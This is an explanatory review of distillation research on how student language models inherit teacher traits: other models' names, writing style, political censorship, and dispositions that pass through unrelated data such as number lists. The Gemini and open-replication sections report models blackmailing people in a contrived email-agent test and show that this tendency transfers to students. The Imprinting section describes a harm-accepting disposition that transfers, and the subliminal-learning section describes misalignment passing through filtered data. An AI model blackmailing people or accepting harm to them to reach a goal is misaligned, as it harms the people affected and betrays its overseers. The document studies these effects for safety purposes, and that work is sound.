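A shift towards the suspected teacher between two versions of a model is better evidence, because it rules out resemblance that was already there. Rawat and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, with its preview version from November 2024. Of the candidates they tested, the later model had moved most towards DeepSeek-R1, which was released between the two. They call this result preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. R1's answers could also have reached QwQ-32B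 through web pages or through another model trained on them. Showing that the developer trained on R1's answers directly would require the training data, records of requests to R1 or the developer's own account. Output in which a student identifies itself as another company's model is a separate clue, and also an imperfect one.

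## Students that claim their teacher's name

When a chatbot claims to be another company's model, people often take this as evidence of distillation. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from March 2026, found that more than a third of 102 released models gave another model's name at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

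Researchers have disagreed about why some models claim to be other models. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found mistaken identities in seven of 27 models. They attributed these to hallucination because the models' outputs were otherwise unlike those of the models they named. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used adversarial prompts to draw out false identity claims and treated them as a measure of distillation. Neither group knew what the models had been trained on. In July 2026, researchers reported an experiment in which they did the fine-tuning themselves. Students often adopted their teacher's name, even though it appeared nowhere in the teacher's answers.

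### Learning a name from nameless answers

The researchers took 1,000 everyday prompts from No Robots, a public dataset that includes answers written by people. Six teachers answered the prompts: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers filtered out any example that mentioned a model, an AI company or AI-related identity. They used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of each student on each teacher's answers, and one more copy on the human answers as a control. They asked every copy 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and had GPT-4.1-mini classify each copy's 176 replies.

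The base model OLMo-3-32B called itself Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on human answers, 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and 54.0% after training on Claude Sonnet 5's. When asked "who do you work for lol", the copy trained on Sonnet 4's answers named Anthropic seven times out of eight.

The control mattered more for GPT. OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of replies before any fine-tuning, 45.5% after training on human answers (the control) and 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers. Comparing only with the untrained model would overstate the effect of GPT-4o's answers, because training on human answers alone produced 20 points of the 45-point rise. Part of the reason is that the control named some AI model in 62.5% of replies, up from 50% for the untrained model.

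The rise in Claude claims is too large to be sampling noise. The 25-point rise in GPT claims is less certain. Its margin of error would be about 10 points either way if all 176 replies were independent, and would be wider if replies to the same question were alike, as they tend to be. The researchers also ran each combination of student and teacher only once, so they could not measure the variation between training runs. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on OLMo-3-32B.

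### How a style could suggest a name

The answers did not contain the names, so the students must have learned them earlier, and the researchers suggested pretraining as the source. Chatbot conversations that people post online are often labelled with the assistant's name, so a model trained on them can learn both how each assistant writes and what it calls itself.

This fits a broader theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). According to this theory, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

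A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 5% of the assistants in a model's pretraining text call themselves Claude, and that a certain manner of answering is 20 times as common from Claude as from the others. If an assistant answers in that manner, the probability that it calls itself Claude is

(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 51%

The student learns the teacher's style from fine-tuning and connects it to the teacher's name through knowledge it already had. If all assistants used that style equally often, the probability of the teacher's name would stay at 5%.

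The best evidence for this explanation is that most students named an older, better-known model from their teacher's family instead of the teacher itself. For example, one Qwen student trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer teachers also tended to have less effect than older ones, perhaps because their style had moved away from the one that students had learned from the web. However, the two Claude teachers had almost the same effect on OLMo-3-32B.

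The student's age also mattered. All nine base models except Pythia, the oldest family, called themselves GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. Only more recent models clearly took Claude's name more often after training on its answers, and only Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 did so with Gemini's. This pattern roughly matches the order in which the assistants became common on the web. OLMo-3's pretraining corpus mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times, and it mentions a wider range of models than earlier corpora do. Counts for the other names are less reliable because "Claude" may refer to a painter and "Gemini" to a constellation.

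These patterns are only correlations. Newer models differ from Pythia in size, training and how much AI text they have seen, and within the same family, larger models responded more strongly. The researchers did not run a direct test, which would compare a model pretrained with labelled AI conversations to one pretrained without them.

### Why some assistants resist

The effect varied much more among ten models that had already been trained as assistants. Nemotron models hardly changed, and the only change in GPT-OSS was that it called itself GPT more often. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B changed the most. Developers usually teach an assistant its own name, and this training probably weakened the effect in some models. The base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B changed much more than their assistant versions.

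When Lee and colleagues pressed models about their origins, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.208 on their stricter measure of false identity claims, and the assistant version scored 0.001. They concluded that base models showed more distillation. But a base model may score higher because it has read about many assistants and hasn't learned which one it is supposed to be.

Whether a model claims another model's name is weak evidence of whether it was trained on that model's text. A model can pick up the name from web text and a small amount of fine-tuning, and a developer who did distil another model can train the name away. However, deleting the teacher's name from the training data may not be enough to stop the student from using it.

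### Claude's answers in caveman speech

To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech, with instructions to keep the content but remove the markdown formatting. An answer that listed places under headings for each country became a series of sentences such as "Brazil have many cities." The researchers then used the rewrites to train the three assistant models that had responded most strongly to the original answers.

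The rewrite removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the original answers had raised claims to be Claude by 66 points, and the rewritten answers still raised them by 28, or 42% of the original effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 evidently responded to something that survived the rewrite, such as which ideas Claude included.

The result shows that the form of the answers matters, but not which part of the form. The rewrite changed vocabulary, grammar and layout at once, introduced a strong new style, and probably lost some detail. By the logic of persona selection, a character who talks like a caveman is unlikely to call itself Claude, whatever else its answers contain. Rewriting the answers in plain prose would have been a less drastic test and might have left more of the effect in place, since Sun and colleagues could still identify the original model from most paraphrases.

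### Teachers that imitate one another

In the July experiment, the teacher wrote its answers in its own style. A follow-up in August 2026 separated style from authorship by having teachers imitate one another. A student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude might call itself Claude, because of the style, or Gemini, because Gemini wrote the answers.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each imitated the other two. The prompt either named the model to imitate or showed three of its answers without naming it. The researchers removed explicit references to identity from the imitations, then trained three students on them: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each combination of teacher, imitated model, method and student had its own training run, for a total of 36. The researchers trained other copies of the students on human answers or the teachers'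 normal answers.

To measure style, the researchers trained a classifier on the teachers' normal answers. It recognised the right teacher 82.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then measured how far its scores moved towards the imitated model:

| Change towards the imitated model | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Teachers' writing, when given a name | 6.2 |
| Teachers' writing, when given three examples | 21.2 |
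| Teachers' writing, average | 13.7 |
| Students' writing, average | 10.6 |
| Students' identity claims, average | 0.3 |

The students picked up most of the change in style, but their identity claims hardly changed. They still claimed to belong to the family of the model that had actually written the answers, at a rate 17.7 points above the control trained on human answers. The students whose style changed most were no more likely than the others to claim the imitated model's name.

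This complicates the simple account in which a student that writes like Claude comes to call itself Claude. The researchers cautiously interpreted it to mean that the features their classifiers detected differ at least partly from those that lead a student to claim a name. They also raised a stronger possibility, that the real author leaves a subtler signature that survives imitation.

### Partial imitation and what the classifiers may miss

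The imitations were far from complete, which weakens the case against style. In 35 of the 36 runs, the students' writing still resembled the actual author's most. If a student adopts the name that best fits its overall style, a small shift towards another model's style would not change the name.

Even if claims rose in proportion to style, the expected change would be small. With a classifier this accurate, switching completely from one teacher's normal style to another's might move the score by about 70 points. The students' scores moved 10.6 points, about 15% of that. Training on a teacher's normal answers raised claims to its name by an average of 17.1 points over the human control, so a proportional rise would be about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the observed change, −1.6 to 2.2 points, only narrowly excludes that.

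The most successful imitation, Gemini imitating GPT-4o from examples, gives stronger evidence because it shifted the students' writing further. The researchers repeated it for a total of three training runs per student. The students' writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT-4o, but their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. However, GPT is a difficult test case because GPT-4o's normal answers had lowered Qwen's claims to be GPT by 25 points, an effect the researchers could not explain. A perfect imitation might therefore have lowered them too.

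The classifiers may also have missed features that still identify a teacher when it imitates another model. A classifier trained to separate three teachers learns whatever distinguishes them most easily, such as favourite words, headings and length, and a teacher may change exactly these features when it imitates another model. The grammatical patterns that Jang and colleagues used to trace teachers may be harder to change, since they persisted in students' answers even after the researchers removed formatting markers. Imitating a style from a few examples is also difficult, and *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that language models struggled to do this with everyday human authors. A teacher's choice of content could also identify it.

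DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception. When it learned from Gemini's imitations of Claude, the balance of its claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points if Gemini's prompt had named Claude and by 15.9 points if the prompt had shown examples. Yet its writing moved towards Claude by only 11.0 points when the prompt had named Claude, compared with 15.6 when it had shown examples. As in the caveman test, DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed to respond to something besides the style that the classifier measured. Perhaps Gemini also copied Claude's way of handling requests when told to answer as Claude.

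One complication with the 17.7-point figure is that training on human answers made DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS much less likely to give their original names, while training on AI answers preserved those names better. GPT-OSS is an OpenAI model, so when it calls itself GPT after training on GPT-4o's answers, it may only be keeping an identity that training on human answers would have weakened. Apart from the repeated case, most of the 36 results came from a single training run, and the follow-up used the same 22 questions as the July experiment.

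The transfer between model families resembles an effect described in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), in which training data passed on a favourable attitude to figures such as Ronald Reagan. It may work differently from subliminal learning, which a later section covers.

### How much comes with the name

A student can adopt a teacher's name without adopting its views. The July researchers tested this with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which called itself Claude in 4.0% of replies after training on human answers and in 40.3% after training on Claude's. They asked it 20 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, five times each. The student kept Qwen's positions and asserted the Chinese government's view far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o did. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers about Taiwan, while both teachers hedged every time.

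The test was preliminary. The student had trained on everyday requests, which gave it little chance to learn Claude's positions on Taiwan, and it called itself Claude in fewer than half of its replies. But if adopting the name had also meant adopting Claude's whole character, at least some of the student's positions on Taiwan should have changed.

Telling a model that it is Claude can change its answers, but does not always. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, from July 2026, tested this with a one-line instruction assigning an identity. Qwen3-235B kept giving the official Chinese line, while GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, gave uncensored answers 85% of the time instead of 17%. Telling GLM that its developer was a Western company had a similar effect, so the change was not specific to Claude.

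GLM's writing also changed when it was told to be Claude, but it did not closely match Claude's. In tests of honesty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, and GLM's use of them rose from 12% to 42%. But GLM also used "I appreciate" in 61% of answers and em dashes in 93%, compared with 1% and 0% for Sonnet. GLM had apparently learned a stereotype of Claude's writing, which fits the idea that models associate names with styles.

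Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern. Without being told to, it called itself Claude in four of ten replies, yet it used Claude's honesty phrases in only 11% of its answers. Telling it to be Claude did not change that figure. Three days later, the same service called itself Kimi in all ten replies, probably because the developer had corrected it.

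## Gemini's habits in the models it trains

After supervised fine-tuning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash sometimes denies that the year is 2026. It also tends to blackmail people in a contrived test and to express distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team looked for the source of all three traits and reported in June 2026 that two came largely from the model that had written the training answers. Deleting the answers that seemed most responsible changed little, but replacing them with another model's answers removed both traits.

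The team had a practical reason to look at fine-tuning, because Google DeepMind had found in an earlier report that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. Filtering out the fine-tuning examples suspected of causing a bad habit is the obvious remedy, but it often worked surprisingly badly.

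### Three traits and seven explanations

A judge model scored each trait:

- For doubts about the date, the team gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026. The score was the percentage of responses that expressed doubt about the year, either in the reasoning or in the answer.
- For blackmail, the team modified a test by Anthropic in which an AI agent handling a company's email discovers an affair that it could use as leverage. The score was the percentage of runs in which the agent resorted to blackmail.
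- For negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model that it was wrong. The score was the average intensity of emotion in its replies, from 0 to 10.

The team considered seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

- Mild examples slip past the filter, and the student generalises from them to stronger forms.
- The teacher's text carries the trait in patterns that have nothing to do with it. This is subliminal learning, which works mainly when teacher and student share a base model.
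- The student learned about Gemini's character in pretraining, and examples that identify it as Gemini bring out the whole character.
- The remaining examples suggest an assistant that would also have the trait, even though none of them shows it.
- The training prompts do not cover the tested situation, so the student falls back on tendencies from pretraining.
- Some prompts lead to odd behaviour however good the answers are, as training only on trick questions might.
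- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no set of fine-tuning answers would remove it.

### Same prompts, different writers

To choose between these explanations, the team compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, which does not have the three traits. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data.
2. Collect four sets of answers to them: the original ones, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.
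3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set.
4. Test every student for the three traits.

All four students had the same base model and the same prompts, so any difference between them had to come from the answers they were trained on or from chance. A trait that appeared in every student would suggest a cause in pretraining or a gap in the prompts, while one that appeared only after training on Gemini's answers would suggest that those answers caused it.

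Blackmail and doubts about the date both persisted in the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not in the one trained on the original Olmo answers. The students of Kimi and GLM showed the same pattern. Teachers with higher scores generally produced students with higher scores, but students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more. The team took this as evidence that students do not simply copy their teachers' traits.

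Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own fine-tuning data to the Olmo prompts, and after that it mattered little which model had written the answers. The cause may be that Gemini's usual prompts have a gap or that some of them provoke frustrated answers. Pretraining seemed to matter too, because Olmo's base model showed less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same data.

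These results rule out some of the seven explanations for the first two traits. Pretraining cannot have made them permanent, since the same base model lost them when trained on other answers. The prompts alone cannot have caused them. The team also argued against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights. If the student had concluded that it was Gemini and adopted Gemini's whole character, all three traits should have moved together.

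The blackmail result has a complication. Olmo 3 probably doesn't blackmail because it is not capable enough, as it almost never notices the opportunity. A student trained on Olmo's answers might have inherited the same blindness. The overall rate is a product of two probabilities:

P(blackmail) = P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmail | notices)

The Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity to blackmail only slightly less often than the other students, but it was the least likely to act on it. As a hypothetical illustration, a student that notices the opportunity in 80% of runs and then blackmails half the time has a blackmail rate of 40%, while one that notices in 70% and then blackmails a tenth of the time has a rate of 7%. Most of that difference comes from what the students do after noticing.

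### Deleting answers and replacing them

The team next looked for the particular answers responsible. As a baseline, it mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. If a trait depends only on the share p of answers that Gemini wrote, its rate should be

p × G + (1 − p) × O

where G is the rate with all Gemini answers and O the rate with all Olmo answers. Doubts about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail was noisier and needed fewer Gemini answers.

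Suppose G is 40% and O is zero. Replacing 734 random Gemini answers out of 10,000 should then lower the rate only to about 37%. But the student stopped doubting the date when the team replaced Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. Replacing the answers to 540 prompts that involved roleplay also stopped the student from blackmailing.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Result |
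|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Trait present |
| Deleted, with their prompts | Gemini's | Almost no change |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Trait gone |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Trait present |

Deleting the date-related examples fails because it leaves nothing in the training loss that directly favours accepting a date over doubting it. The student has to generalise from the rest of the data, which Gemini also wrote. Replacement restores the prompts with answers that treat the date normally, and a student that treats the date as doubtful predicts those answers badly.

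A calculation shows how much the effects of deleting and replacing examples can differ. Suppose that, judging from the other 9,266 answers, their writer is four times as likely to doubt the date as to accept it. If the developer deletes the date-related examples, the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Suppose instead that the developer replaces them with 734 answers, each 1% more likely to come from a writer that accepts the date than from one that doubts it. Together they shift the odds by a factor of 1.01⁷³⁴, or about 1,500, and the probability of a doubter falls below 0.3%. Real examples are not independent pieces of evidence, so the true shift would be smaller.

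The team could not tell whether the other answers point towards the trait by suggesting a whole character or just by containing milder versions of the same behaviour. It interpreted the blackmail as a result of Gemini's strong tendency to play roles, with Gemini treating the test as another role.

The roleplay result fits that interpretation, but almost every set of Gemini answers that the team added to Olmo's raised the blackmail rate. Even refusals to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, raised it. Roleplay may therefore be one of several causes of blackmail. No other set the team tried had more effect on doubts about the date than its size would predict.

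The date trait has also been hard to find elsewhere. A reader of the Google DeepMind report tried a few open models and found that two of Google's Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did. Another researcher gave 64 documents to each of 11 Gemma and Gemini models and found no such doubt, even in Gemini 3 Flash, so that test may have been too weak to detect the trait.

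### When filtering works

Rosser and Lee studied filtering on Olmo 3 itself. They fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold text, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by their apparent influence on each behaviour, using a judge model, the student's internal activations and other methods. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

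For most behaviours, filtering the training data worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the student say "your feelings are valid" less often. Students trained only on coding problems also showed most of the behaviours to some degree. Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. It did not increase after training on code alone, and filtering reduced it.

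Filtering also worked when the cause was narrow and easy to recognise. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave harmful answers on other subjects 18.7% of the time. A judge model flagged 97.3% of the bad advice, and removing everything it flagged brought the rate to zero. Removing half of the examples at random lowered the rate only to 13.9%.

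When Rosser and Lee stripped every bold marker from the training answers, the student still used bold as often as before. They suspect that the model had learned this and other assistant habits before fine-tuning, because an earlier training stage had included assistant-style text. The answers also kept the rest of their layout, so they may still have resembled text that normally contains bold. The training run was small, and judges rated only 49% of the student's answers as usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. A longer run on the altered answers might have changed the habit.

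### An open replication

A researcher repeated the main experiments with openly available models, using about 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, which makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation. The researcher trained all the students with LoRA, usually for one pass over the data.

The blackmail teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter assistant from NVIDIA.

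| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 roleplay examples deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Replacing 4.2% of the examples removed about four-fifths of the increase, but deleting the same examples removed none of it. The 25.8% figure combines three training runs, which ranged from 21% to 31%, so the difference from 8.7% is unlikely to be chance. Almost all of the blackmail occurred when the scenario gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

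The trait did not transfer to two other students. Qwen3.5-9B-Base had the same teacher but blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. In one run, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent an ordinary warning about strategy. Llama 3.2 3B blackmailed once in 30 runs, but about half of its completions broke down into gibberish, so it was probably too weak for the test.

Negative emotion transferred, unlike in Google DeepMind's experiment. Qwen3.5-9B-Base expressed more of it after training on Gemma 3 27B's answers than after training on a Llama model's. When 1,011 answers that showed even slight negative emotion were removed, the trained model's average score was 0.68 out of 10. Combining several judging passes nearly doubled the number of removed answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs. The emotion was mostly mild and much weaker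 than Gemma's.

The researcher also tested whether the Qwen student expressed distress because it had learned to identify itself as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped the student from calling itself Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion. A teacher's name and emotional tone can therefore transfer separately. Similarly, the Qwen student that called itself Claude kept its original position on Taiwan.

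The last trait was political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, often denies facts that embarrass the Chinese government. The test used 90 questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) and measured the share of documented facts that a model actively denied. The teacher denied about 44%. The Llama 3.2 3B base model denied about 1% before training and about 35% afterwards.

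The researcher had already filtered the training data to remove sensitive content about China, but the filter flagged only four of the 20,000 examples, so the denials seemed to come from answers on other subjects. Later experiments by other researchers suggest that more general political content may be responsible. The filter would have missed, for example, an evasive answer about protest in another country. The untrained Llama is also a weak baseline, since a base model that has not learned to answer questions may neither state nor deny many facts.

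Adding a small number of relevant examples had a large effect in either direction. The researcher wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the 20,000. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained on Qwen's answers to these prompts, and about 5% when trained on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is more honest on these subjects.

### Finance lessons from a censored teacher

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (July 2026), Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla found no transfer of censorship when they used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an American model. All three work at CTGT, which sells distilled models to financial firms and so has an interest in showing that distillation is safe. According to Semafor, the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese models, but financial firms hesitate to adopt anything derived from one. CTGT released its prompts,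 scoring rules and code so that others can check the result.

The team wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive Chinese subject with a similar event elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from four American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The team then compared the scores within each pair, so that a model that avoids all difficult subjects would not look like one that protects a single government.

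| Model | Chinese subjects | Matched subjects | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

These figures come from the 76 pairs on core political subjects. The other 76 covered economic events, such as a freeze on bank deposits in Henan province. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32 points, while the three GPT-OSS models had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

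The result is convincing for this one student, but the training gave censorship little chance to transfer. Gorlla described the method in an online discussion, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. GPT-OSS attempted a problem, and when it made a mistake, the researchers inserted a hint and trained it on the next 100 or so tokens of the corrected reasoning. A commenter quoted the report's counts of 220 training prompts and 176 on-policy examples. None of the data involved sensitive Chinese subjects, and Gorlla said the team had expected no transfer.

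The student also seems to have learned little that was specific to DeepSeek, since the version of GPT-OSS that learned from its own corrected reasoning did equally well on finance in every run. This may help explain why the student showed no sign of DeepSeek's politics.

The two studies of censorship differ in almost every respect:

| | Qwen to Llama | DeepSeek to GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | About 20,000 on many subjects | 220 on finance |
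| What the student learned from | Whole answers by the teacher | Short corrections to its own reasoning |
| Student before training | 3-billion-parameter base model | 120-billion-parameter assistant |
| Test | Share of documented facts denied | Gap between matched questions |
| Outcome | Denials rose from about 1% to 35% | No significant change |

The tests could give different results even for the same student. A model that had become more evasive or less truthful about every government would deny more of the facts about China but show no gap between matched questions. Running CTGT's pairs on the Llama student would show how much of its change was specific to China.

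### A disposition carried by science answers

A student model can pick up a teacher's traits even from narrow training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that a student can pick up a teacher's attitude to human harm from correct answers to science questions.

Two versions of Qwen3-32B were trained on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people in order to reach a goal and the other to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which an AI manager must choose between its objective and someone's safety, the original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9%, and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. Neither version's general ability or refusal of harmful requests changed significantly.

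All the teachers then answered questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly, so all the students trained on the same questions with correct answers. None of the examples contained a harmful request or a refusal. In a separate experiment, Tang and Yen used on-policy training, where the teachers only scored the students' own answers. The table shows how often the students avoided harm.

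| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Each student moved towards its teacher's disposition. The effect was smaller with on-policy training, and for Qwen it came almost entirely from the harm-accepting teacher. Even so, the on-policy result shows that a student can acquire a disposition without training on any of the teacher's text.

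The students of the harm-avoiding teacher were safer, but also less willing to take useful actions that put only property at risk. The teachers had no consistent effect on whether students complied with harmful requests. Transfer was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

These students were already assistants, one came from an unrelated model family, and they trained only on reasoning and knowledge questions, so none of those conditions alone can explain why CTGT found no transfer. The amount of data is a more likely reason, since the on-policy students in *Imprinting* trained on 6,943 questions and CTGT's student on 176 examples. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that hidden traits became easier to detect in students as the amount of teacher-written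 data grew, though less reliably between model families. But Tang and Yen had deliberately strengthened their teachers' dispositions, and an attitude to risk may transfer more easily than a set of political positions.

To find what passed the disposition to the students, Tang and Yen marked the positions where the two versions of the teacher would have chosen different next tokens. These positions made up about 2% of each answer and often held ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Excluding them from the training loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the gap between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Excluding the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce the gap.

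Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the effect either. Replacing answers succeeded in the blackmail experiments, but there the other model answered the prompt from scratch, whereas a paraphrase keeps the teacher's reasoning and many of its words. When Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, about two-thirds of the words at the marked positions still distinguished the teachers.

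The paraphrasing model could also add its own disposition. Training the Qwen student on Ministral-8B's paraphrases of the original teacher's answers lowered its harm avoidance by 14.5 points compared with the untrained model, while training it on Granite's paraphrases raised it by 18.6 points. A developer who uses another model to replace or rewrite a teacher's answers therefore needs to know that model's habits too.

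Later safety training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tang and Yen used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Afterwards, the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 65.5% of cases, up from 28.1%, but the student of the original teacher reached 72.5%. The equivalent Qwen students reached 39.3% and 52.1% respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data backfired, and every student then avoided harm in less than 8% of cases.

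## Traits carried by unrelated data

Tang and Yen's science answers were ordinary prose, so a teacher's disposition could show in their wording. A list of numbers can reveal far less of a disposition, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student could pick up its teacher's favourite animal from such lists, an effect they called subliminal learning.

### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

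In the main experiment, the researchers gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. They asked it to continue short sequences of numbers and discarded every answer that broke a strict numbers-only format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers without giving it the system prompt.

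The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups had trained on model-written numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

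The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to math problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but a student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number lists from a misaligned teacher had the same effect, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

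Cloud and colleagues found no sign of the traits when they read the data. Language models could not reliably detect the traits either, whether asked to classify the data or shown many examples in a prompt. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so their order matters.

### A shared starting point

Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Transfer between different GPT models mostly failed too, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably came from the same checkpoint. The data therefore seem to contain patterns specific to one model rather than the idea of an owl, which other capable models might have picked up.

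Traits can also pass between different model families, though more weakly. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named the cat in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57–80% of answers.

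Cloud and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra ones with no task, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. Training the teacher on labelled digits also changes its ghost outputs, because they share the network's inner layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits even though it sees no digits or labels during training.

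A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Both weights start at 0. The digit output is a, and a second output unrelated to digits, the ghost output, is a + b. Training the teacher on digits raises a to 0.1, so its ghost output also rises to 0.1. A student trained to match only the ghost output raises both weights equally, to 0.05. Its digit output moves half as far as the teacher's, without any training on digits. If the student's ghost output were b − a, the same training would lower a to −0.05, moving its digit output away from the teacher's. Different starting weights can cause this kind of mismatch in a real network.

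### The theorem and its limits

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single small step of training. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss that the teacher was trained to reduce, such as its error on digits. The teacher takes a small step down this loss, which moves its weights by

Δ_T = −ε ∇L(θ₀)

Let J(x) be the matrix showing how much each output on input x changes when each weight changes. After its step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size α to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

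Δ_S = α E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] Δ_T

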